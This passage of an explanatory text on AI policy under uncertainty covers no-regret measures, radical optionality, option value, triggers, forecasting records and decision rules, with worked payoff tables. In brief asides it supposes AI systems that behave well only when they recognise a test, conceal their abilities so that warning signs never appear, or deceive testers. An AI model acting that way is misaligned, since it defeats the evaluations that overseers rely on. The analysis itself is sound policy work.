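A measure is *no-regret* if adding it to a plan doesn't lower the payoff in any state in the decision table. If it also raises the payoff in at least one state, the plan without it is dominated, like the foundation's grant without the clause for redirecting unspent money. A measure that lowers the payoff a little in some states is only *low-regret*, and the planner has to decide whether the gains in other states are worth that loss.

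### Measures for every future

The best-known list of no-regret policies comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they don't think putting probabilities on AI risks can settle the matter. They want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false.

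Their main recommendation is *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They divide the measures into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
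- Preparing defences, including early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Spreading AI and control over it more widely, by promoting competition, releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe all the groups as no-regret policies except the last, which would spread AI widely. That would help if AI is a normal technology, because the main danger would then be a few people or companies using it to gain too much power. But it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, because control might require keeping the technology in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work, since measures against one danger can make the other worse. For now, they would pursue these policies cautiously and prepare to change course if AI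 develops differently than they expect.

Some of these measures are easier to reverse than others. A government can merge its regulators later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are public. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting models also does damage. It concentrates the market, so a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, and it leaves much safety research to the few people inside the leading companies.

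They returned to this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on this scale and say it could give defenders more time. Restricting access to the most capable models might also help for a while, but they think open models are only months behind.

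They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is not good at. Even transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support, had not led to concrete federal action. So a measure can have wide support as a no-regret policy and still not be adopted.

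In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They now also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, partly to get early warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice to be ready to change course depends on such warnings.

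The phrase "no-regrets" also came up repeatedly at a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises. The participants disagreed about timelines but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. Several of them wanted agencies to write plans for misuse or loss of control and to test the plans in war games. After the meeting the federation proposed six options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse:

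- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with warning signs to watch for
- government capacity to test AI systems
- national security planning and war games
- secure channels for developers to share information
- a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer work with allies

The participants used "no-regrets" to describe steps that improve preparedness without requiring a confident forecast. This is a weaker standard than doing no harm in any future. For example, a fire drill makes sense without a forecast of fires, but it wastes a morning if no fire ever occurs.

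### Useful on every timeline, but perhaps not enough

In *Import AI 405*, published in March 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic listed four measures he had advocated because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040: outside testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He then asked whether these would be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!" (Clark, 2025).

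A government that adopts no-regret measures can still do badly if it chooses the wrong strategy. Suppose a package of such measures adds 2 points to every payoff in the AI table. Every planner should adopt it, but it doesn't change how expected value, maximin or minimax regret ranks the four strategies. With the package, a government that chose Proceed would get 2 points instead of 0 if timelines were short and alignment was hard, while Halt would give it 47.

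Clark also listed actions that might be necessary on short timelines but regrettable on long ones. Extreme security would make life miserable for people at AI companies and slow their work, and companies might later abandon it. Mandatory third-party testing before release would add friction and could provoke a political backlash, as California's SB 1047 did. Publicising specific misuses of AI might persuade policymakers to act, but it could also inspire someone to attempt them, and if the predicted harm never came, policymakers might ignore later warnings.

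Both of Clark's lists include testing and security, one in mild form and the other in strong form. Whether a measure is no-regret can therefore depend on how far a government takes it. The mild versions require little of anyone, which is a reason to doubt that they would be enough in an emergency.

### Testing the label

One way to test a supposed no-regret policy is to look for a future in which people would wish they had left it out.

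The Federation of American Scientists also recommends third-party testing where appropriate. If alignment is easy, the main drawbacks are expense and delay, which are small when testing is voluntary. The outcome is worse if alignment is hard and the tests miss the problem, perhaps because the AI behaves well only when it recognises a test. Officials might then allow a release that they would have delayed without the pass. Testing is low-regret if officials treat a pass as weak evidence of safety, but it could be very harmful if they treat it as proof.

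**Incident reporting** comes closest to being a no-regret policy. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) describe a proposed US rule, since abandoned, that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and security measures. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They accept that more onerous rules could harm innovation.

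A reporting system can mislead officials if companies leave things out. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the European duty to report has important limitations. Two incidents that came to light in 2026, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal, also show the risk of underreporting. A government that took silence as evidence of safety could be worse off than one that knew it had no information. Punishing companies for what they report could make underreporting worse, so the Federation of American Scientists suggests channels that let them report without fear of unclear or punitive responses.

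**Securing model weights.** If alignment is hard, it is very important to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model and running it without safeguards. Winter and Bullock add that a government can hardly control how people use a system if a foreign rival already has it. They propose detailed voluntary standards, which seem low-regret. Tight security has greater drawbacks than Clark's example suggests, because it can also keep out independent safety researchers. Good security would also help a company or government that abuses a very powerful model hold on to that power.

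Clark counts building chip factories and power stations as a no-regret policy because they help companies build and secure better technology. But if alignment is hard, more computing power could bring dangerous AI sooner and leave less time for safety research. The effect would be small if AI arrives before the factories are finished, and larger if it arrives in the 2030s. Someone who favours a halt would regard this measure as harmful, so it isn't a no-regret policy.

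All four measures also use money, staff and political attention. A legislature that passes a reporting law may feel it has dealt with AI and not return to the subject for years. That would matter most to people who want stricter measures, such as a treaty against frontier development. Winter and Bullock oppose these stricter measures and say none has a realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they argue that people who favour them should support the modest ones in the meantime.

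### Paying for the ability to act later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) propose a strategy of *radical optionality*, in which the government avoids heavy regulation for now while building its ability to regulate well if that becomes necessary. Besides reporting, evaluation and security, they recommend protecting whistleblowers, hiring far more technical experts and writing rules that regulators can update quickly.

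The case rests on four assumptions. AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it. A technology with large military uses will need some government oversight. And it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design legal powers, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably act too late.

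The strategy is radical because it requires so much spending. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*). They reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of helping with so large a transition would justify the measure a thousand times over.

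This is an expected-value argument, and the thousandfold return is a strong claim. A measure that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working needs a benefit of $20 billion to break even, but $20 trillion to return a thousand times its cost. The argument also doesn't help a government choose between two measures that both pass. It doesn't account for a measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing harm, either. Winter and Bullock partly avoid this problem by recommending only measures that seem likely to do more good than harm.

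### What an option is worth

*Option value* is the amount by which expected value rises when a planner can decide later, with better information, instead of committing now. Suppose a government can leave AI developers alone, license them strictly now, or prepare for two years and then decide. Strict licensing is hard to repeal, and a government that hasn't prepared can't introduce it in time later. After two years, the government will know whether alignment is easy or hard. Preparing reduces the payoff by 2 points.

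| | Easy alignment | Hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave alone** | 100 | 0 |
| **License now** | 60 | 50 |
| **Prepare, then decide** | 98 | 48 |

The prepared government leaves developers alone if alignment proves easy and licenses them if it proves hard. With a credence of 0.3 in hard alignment, leaving developers alone has an expected value of 70 and licensing now has 57. Deciding later has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, before subtracting 2 points for preparation. The option value is therefore 85 − 70 = 15 points, and the government's net gain is 13.

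The value of the option depends on how unsure the planner is. It is zero for someone certain that alignment is easy or that it is hard, because new information wouldn't change their choice. It peaks at about 22 points when the credence in hard alignment is 44%, where leaving developers alone and licensing now have equal expected value. With a 2-point deduction for the preparation itself, preparing has the highest expected value for any credence between 4% and 95%. Planners who would otherwise choose opposite policies can therefore agree to prepare first.

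Preparing is also the best option under most of the other rules. Minimax regret favours it because its largest regret is only 2, compared with 40 for licensing now and 50 for leaving developers alone. The Hurwicz rule favours it whenever the weight on the best payoff is between 0.05 and 0.96. An info-gap planner might start from a credence of 0.3 in hard alignment and require an expected value of at least 60. Preparing meets that requirement up to a credence of 0.76, while leaving developers alone meets it only up to 0.4 and licensing now fails even at 0.3.

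Licensing now is still the best option under maximin, because its worst payoff is 50 and the worst payoff from preparing is 48. But Winter and Bullock expect unprepared governments to regulate badly. If the payoff from licensing now in the hard case were 47 instead of 50, preparing would be the best option under maximin too.

Expected-value reasoning can favor keeping options open, just as robust methods do. In Bostrom's expected-value calculations, when tests could show how dangerous a superintelligence was, the best time to launch it depended on the test results. The decision rules disagree most sharply when a planner has to choose once and can't revise the choice.

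Releasing a powerful open model ends the chance to restrict it, whereas holding it back for a year leaves both choices available. Some choices that look like waiting also use up options. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about a 2025 proposal to stop US states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They thought Congress was unlikely to reverse such a ban or replace the state laws soon, because it passes few laws. The Senate removed the proposal from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1.

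A government that has prepared to act may also be tempted to do so when it shouldn't. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers for fear of abuse, and say the powers they do recommend don't lend themselves to it. Clark agrees with all their recommendations but warns that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a power into something much more forceful than intended. In the example, needless licensing loses 40 points when alignment is easy. With a credence of 0.3 that alignment is hard, preparing is still better than leaving developers alone unless the government would license needlessly in more than about 46% of cases where alignment is easy. That figure doesn't account for worse abuses, such as a government using its control of AI to stay in power.

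### Warning signs and triggers

An *adaptive plan* sets out what to do now, which signs to watch for, and what to do if they appear. RDM studies often produce such plans. Winter and Bullock recommend a legal version called the *if-then commitment*, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. The Federation of American Scientists suggests possible signs, such as AI that can work alone for long periods or automate much of research and development.

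A trigger for regulation has to measure the right thing. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. A trigger based on the bill's threshold could have missed it. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, because amending a law takes many months if it happens at all.

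The sign also has to come early enough. Research by METR, which Clark described in *Import AI 405*, found that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. Suppose a government thinks AI will become dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and plans to start setting up licensing when AI reaches 40 hours. At that rate, the two doublings in between would give 14 months of warning. If licensing takes 12 months to set up, the government has two months to spare.

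If progress becomes twice as fast, as METR now estimates it has at Anthropic, the warning shrinks to seven months and licensing starts five months too late. The government could lower the trigger to about 15 hours, which would restore the 12 months of warning, or keep it at 40 hours and prepare in advance so that licensing takes only six months to start. The strongest practical argument for Winter and Bullock's early spending is that preparation lets a government wait longer for evidence and still act in time.

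Institutions and experts have misjudged exponential growth before. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, and in early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. These examples support preparing early, but they also suggest that officials might see a warning sign and not believe it.

Signs can also conflict. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research at one company. But when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A trigger based on the speed of progress might already have fired, while one based on independent research would not have. An AI that concealed its abilities could prevent either sign from appearing.

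An earlier trigger means fewer late responses but more false alarms, and the best balance depends on the planner's credences. In the licensing example, a missed danger loses 48 points if alignment is hard, and a false alarm loses 40 if it is easy. For a planner with a credence of 0.3 in hard alignment, cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point is worth about as much as cutting the miss rate by two. At a credence of 0.6, cutting the miss rate by one point is worth almost twice as much as the same cut in the false-alarm rate.

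The rules again lead to different choices if signs might come too late. Suppose a late sign leaves the prepared government with a payoff of 0 when alignment is hard. Maximin and minimax regret then favor licensing now, however unlikely a late sign is. A planner who maximizes expected value with a credence of 0.3 in hard alignment should still prepare and wait, unless the chance of a late sign is above 90%. With a credence of 0.6, the planner should license now if that chance is above about 49%.

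## Whether AI risks and timelines can be given usable probabilities

When a government is deciding whether to license AI developers now or wait for a warning sign, an expected-value calculation can favor one option if the government puts the probability that alignment is hard at 0.3, and the other if it puts it at 0.6. Neither figure comes from a measurement. If nobody can defend such figures, a planner has good reason to use a decision rule that doesn't need them.

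### The argument against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can defend the probabilities people quote for human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for this risk.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

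Forecasters can also calculate probabilities from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often a civilisation-ending asteroid hits Earth. Technological progress and governance follow no comparable law, so forecasters can't calculate AI risks and timelines this way.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

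| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower one, and few participants changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that success on other questions can't show whose extinction estimate to trust. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence which forecaster was better.

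That number assumes that the two people answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, as people in a tournament do, about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A large tournament on rare events could therefore expose the habit. It still wouldn't show that skill at predicting rare accidents carries over to superintelligence, so the argument depends mostly on the missing reference class.

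Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and they don't think a forecaster's hunch is good enough. Tokson replies that much existing law would fail if it could never rest on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that this claim needs a defensible probability as much as the claims they criticise, which seems right.

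### Splitting the risk into parts

Tokson thinks forecasters do have precedents if they divide the risk into three parts. For the chance that people build AI more capable than themselves, they can look at the games and tests where AI already beats humans. For the chance that such AI is misaligned, they can look at systems that have misbehaved, such as one that deleted the data it was supposed to sort. For the chance that misaligned AI wipes people out, they can look at what humans and invasive species have done to other animals. They then multiply the three estimates.

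The method works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. It also multiplies the uncertainty. Here are some invented ranges, none of them outlandish:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **People build AI more capable than humans** | 50% | 90% |
| **That AI is misaligned** | 10% | 60% |
| **Misaligned AI of that kind causes extinction** | 5% | 50% |
| **All three** | 0.25% | 27% |

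The results differ by a factor of about 100, much like the tournament's. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates finds something similar with components whose uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he warns that averages mislead in such calculations. If each part in the table is equally likely to be at its low or its high figure, the risk is below 5% in six of the eight combinations, but the average is 6.7%. Someone who maximizes expected value has to use the 6.7%, because the other two combinations contribute most of the risk.

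The precedents also become weaker evidence later in the chain. AI's progress so far is good evidence about its further progress, but misbehaviour in today's systems is weaker evidence about the behaviour of far more capable ones. Tokson notes that human dominance has raised the rate of extinctions to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. But that rate covers all species, and plenty of animals much less capable than humans are thriving, so it doesn't clearly show what would happen to any particular species, including ours.

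Tokson is right that forecasters have some relevant evidence, and dividing the risk into parts shows which part they disagree about. But multiplying the probabilities of those parts gives a number that is nothing like an insurer's estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts also can't assign probabilities to harms nobody has thought of. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, attach probabilities and losses to them. US insurers already do something like this for terrorism. The federal government asks them, in a data request, to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method would give officials numbers with reasons they could inspect, but it can't make the numbers accurate. Underwriters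 would also lack their usual financial incentive to price extinction correctly, because they would never have to pay the claim.

### Knight and Keynes against Savage and Friedman

Economists argued about this long before AI. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes later wrote that the odds in roulette are known and life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, but that "we simply do not know" the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. He thought people cope by assuming that the future will resemble the present, trusting current prices or copying the majority. A government does the last of these when it adopts the median answer from a survey of AI researchers. Keynes thought all three habits were liable to collapse.

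Savage and Friedman replied that people's choices reveal probabilities anyway, but this doesn't show that those probabilities are worth acting on. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that we could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on it. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because Savage showed that a consistent planner behaves as if they had probabilities, while Knight and Keynes asked whether those probabilities reflect anything in the world.

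Both can be right, unless a planner can reasonably violate Savage's axioms. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the best-known argument that this can be reasonable. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet on red** | $100 | 0 | 0 |
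| **Bet on black** | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| **Bet on red or yellow** | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| **Bet on black or yellow** | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same for both bets in each pair and so shouldn't affect which one people prefer. People seem to want known odds, which they get with red (30 in 90) and with black or yellow (60 in 90).

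Ellsberg informally asked colleagues such questions, and some kept their choices after he explained that those choices conflicted with the axiom. He reported that Savage himself was among those who wanted to break it. Their responses show that careful people can treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and that one set of probabilities can't describe everything they care about.

It doesn't show that they are right to do so. Suppose someone has bet on black or yellow, and hears after the draw that the ball isn't yellow. They now hold a bet on black and would probably pay to swap it for red, although they turned down a bet on red or yellow earlier. Howard Raiffa added that a fair coin removes the unknown odds. If you bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, your chance of winning is one in three whatever the mixture, the same as for red. Anyone who can choose the colour this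 way has no reason to pay extra for red.

The urn is also much simpler than AI policy. It has only three colours, and one bet in each pair has known odds. A government deciding whether to halt AI development or let it proceed faces unknown odds either way, so a dislike of unknown odds doesn't tell it which to choose.

### Using a range instead of a number

A planner who can't justify a single estimate may still be able to justify upper and lower limits. Sunstein calls this *bounded uncertainty*, and it often allows *breakeven analysis*, which means working out how high a figure would have to be to change the decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall. The method fails when the range includes values on both sides of the breakeven point,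 as when a technology is worth $900 million but could do almost any amount of harm.

In the four-strategy AI table, a government with a credence of 0.6 in short timelines should choose Build if the probability of hard alignment is between about 18% and 80%. It can therefore act without deciding between an adviser who puts that probability at 20% and one who puts it at 75%.

When the range is wider, a planner can represent the uncertainty by a set of probabilities. Suppose the government says only that short timelines have a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, that hard alignment has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, and that the two are independent. The set then includes the probabilities used by all four expected-value planners from earlier, each of whom favoured a different option.

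| | Ranks first at these probabilities of short and hard | Lowest expected value in the set |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 0.6 and 0.1 | 21.2 |
| **Sprint** | 0.8 and 0.6 | **43.6** |
| **Build** | 0.6 and 0.3 | 33.4 |
| **Halt** | 0.8 and 0.8 | 40.6 |

The permissive rule that Mogensen and Thorstad criticise accepts any strategy that ranks first somewhere in the set. It allows all four strategies here, so it doesn't help the government choose. Another rule, which forbids a strategy only if some alternative has a higher expected value everywhere in the set, also allows all four. A strict rule that requires a strategy to rank first everywhere in the set allows none.

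In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that a planner who meets a weaker set of axioms than Savage's acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and picked the strategy with the highest minimum expected value across that set. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. Their main change was to limit the independence axiom to cases where the planner mixes both strategies with the same guaranteed payoff. They also assumed that the planner never dislikes hedging between two equally good strategies.

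The rule fits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, where people commonly prefer a bet on red to one on black, but a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. Red has a one-in-three chance, while black might have none. Black or yellow has a two-in-three chance, while red or yellow might have only one in three.

In the AI table the rule picks Sprint. It is less pessimistic than maximin over states, which picks Halt, because it uses only the probabilities in the set, which exclude certain disaster. But the choice depends on the set's limits. If the government raised its upper limit for hard alignment from 80% to above about 86%, the rule would pick Halt, and if the government ruled out no probabilities, the rule would be the same as maximin. Someone has to defend the 80% limit, which may be almost as hard as defending a single probability.

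Narrowing the set of probabilities can help more than changing the decision rule. If the government could agree that the probability of hard alignment is between 0.3 and 0.5, neither Proceed nor Halt would rank first for any probabilities in the set. The choice between Build and Sprint would then depend mostly on timelines. If the probability of hard alignment is 0.4, Build is better when the probability of short timelines is below about 0.69, and Sprint is better when it is higher.

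### How forecasters of AI progress have done

Forecasts of progress are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and participants had given low probabilities to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
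|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusted the tournament's risk estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts'. These results weaken that advice, at least for AI progress. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to improve faster than it did. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

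Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one in September. Todd, whose forecasts were better than most, expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but, like humans, underestimate AI.

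Forecasting errors that always run in the same direction can be partly corrected. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have worked quite well. A planner could therefore give more weight to forecasts of fast progress. The correction may stop working if limits on chips or electricity slow progress.

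Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the largest 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the median year was 2116. Answers 69 years apart to such similar questions suggest that respondents did not hold one settled view. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey in 2022.

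Narrow definitions avoid ambiguity but can make a forecast less useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, because the site defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought it meant little for policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel uses a broader definition of artificial general intelligence, which is closer to what a planner needs, but it may take decades to learn whether the panel's forecasts were right.

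Timelines have usable probabilities in a limited sense. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates for 2029 differ by a factor of about two and a half, whereas the tournament's extinction estimates differed by a factor of 100. A planner can use a range that covers both timeline estimates and revise it as results come in.

### What a record could settle

In 2026, estimates of the probability of catastrophe still varied widely depending on who was asked. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% to a similar question, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) warns that people chose to attend. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of 241 AI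 models to the researchers' question. The models were trained on human writing, so their answers aren't an independent check.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a more precisely defined event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Giving separate estimates for slow and rapid progress helps planners because it connects the risk to timelines, which are easier to check, but it doesn't make either percentage easier to verify.

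The two kinds of question differ in how much we can learn from each result. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% and another 20% to each of a series of unrelated AI milestones. If one of them has the probabilities right, about 15 results will on average favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. Actual AI milestones are related, since a general speed-up brings all of them forward, so a real test needs more questions spread over several years. Such a test can still be completed within the time a government has to plan.

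In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A catastrophe may leave nobody to score these forecasts, and reaching 2100 without one would be only 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' estimate as on the worried group's.

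In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction, so researchers could not use it, as they had hoped, to decide whose long-term estimates to believe. The next questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% probability and domain experts 9%. If the people who do best on such questions agree about extinction, their view will deserve more weight, but it would still be an extrapolation from benchmarks and announcements to an event unlike any of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

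Smaller disasters are easier to learn from. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and about a one-in-six chance by 2031. Researchers could also make forecasts about parts of alignment difficulty that can be scored, such as how likely the next model is to deceive its testers, or whether a safety method that works on one generation will work on the next. A few years of such forecasts could narrow the range of probabilities for hard alignment, which is what the government in the AI table most needs. They couldn't fully settle it, because the question is how hard it is to align AI that matches top experts, and nobody can test such AI before it exists.

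A planner also has to know how each strategy would change these probabilities, and forecasters have less of a track record on that. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the institute is now testing them on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results, which they can't do with a real decision such as halting AI development.

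## Whether to cover all futures or favour those where effort matters most

Even a foundation that trusts its probabilities has to decide which futures to prepare for. If it thinks advanced AI is probably twenty years away, it could spend mainly on that future, spread its money across every plausible arrival date, or concentrate on the arrival dates for which its money would do the most good.

*Leverage* is how much a planner's effort changes the outcome in a given state. If a year of work would raise the payoff under short timelines from 30 to 40, its leverage there is 10 points. The expected gain from a project is then:

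Expected gain = Σ P(s) · L(s), summed over all states

Here P(s) is the credence in state s, and L(s) is the project's leverage in that state. A planner who maximizes expected value ranks projects by probability times leverage, so an unlikely future can deserve most of the effort if leverage there is high enough.

Suppose the foundation has a credence of 0.2 in short timelines and can fund one of two projects:

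| | Leverage if short | Leverage if long | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency safety work** | 10 | 0 | **2.0** |
| **Field-building** | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

Emergency work has the higher expected gain even though long timelines are four times as likely as short ones. Field-building's expected gain is higher only if the credence in short timelines is below one sixth.

Minimax regret favours emergency work however likely short timelines are, because choosing it wrongly loses 2 points and choosing field-building wrongly loses 10. Robust satisficing can favour doing some of each. If the foundation requires a gain of at least 4 under short timelines and 1 under long ones, neither project alone meets both requirements, but an even split does, gaining 5 and 1. The split has an expected gain of only 1.8, so a planner maximizing expected value would reject it unless each project had diminishing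 returns.

### Futures in which nothing helps

If every strategy has the same payoff in some future, nothing the planner chooses has any leverage there. One example is the collapse that gave every strategy in the AI table a payoff of 0. Another would be a future in which AI turns out well whatever anyone does, so that every strategy is worth 100. The government's choice after adding either column to the original four would be:

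| Rule | Original table | Every strategy worth 0 in the new state | Every strategy worth 100 in the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected value, 0.6 short and 0.3 hard** | Build | Build | Build |
| **Minimax regret** | Sprint | Sprint | Sprint |
| **Maximin** | Halt | Four-way tie | Halt |
| **Hurwicz, equal weights on best and worst** | Sprint | Proceed | Halt |

Under expected value, the new state lowers or raises the four scores without changing their order, provided the government shrinks its other credences in proportion. So someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does should choose as if that possibility didn't exist. Minimax regret also keeps its ranking in both cases.

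Under the Hurwicz rule, by contrast, a government could switch from Sprint to the boldest or the most cautious strategy because of a future it can't influence. In the hopeless case all four worst payoffs are 0, so Proceed wins at any positive weight on the best payoff. In the guaranteed success all four best payoffs are 100, so Halt wins at any weight below 1. One of Milnor's conditions rules out such switches by requiring that adding the same amount to every payoff in a column leave the choice unchanged. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule both break this condition.

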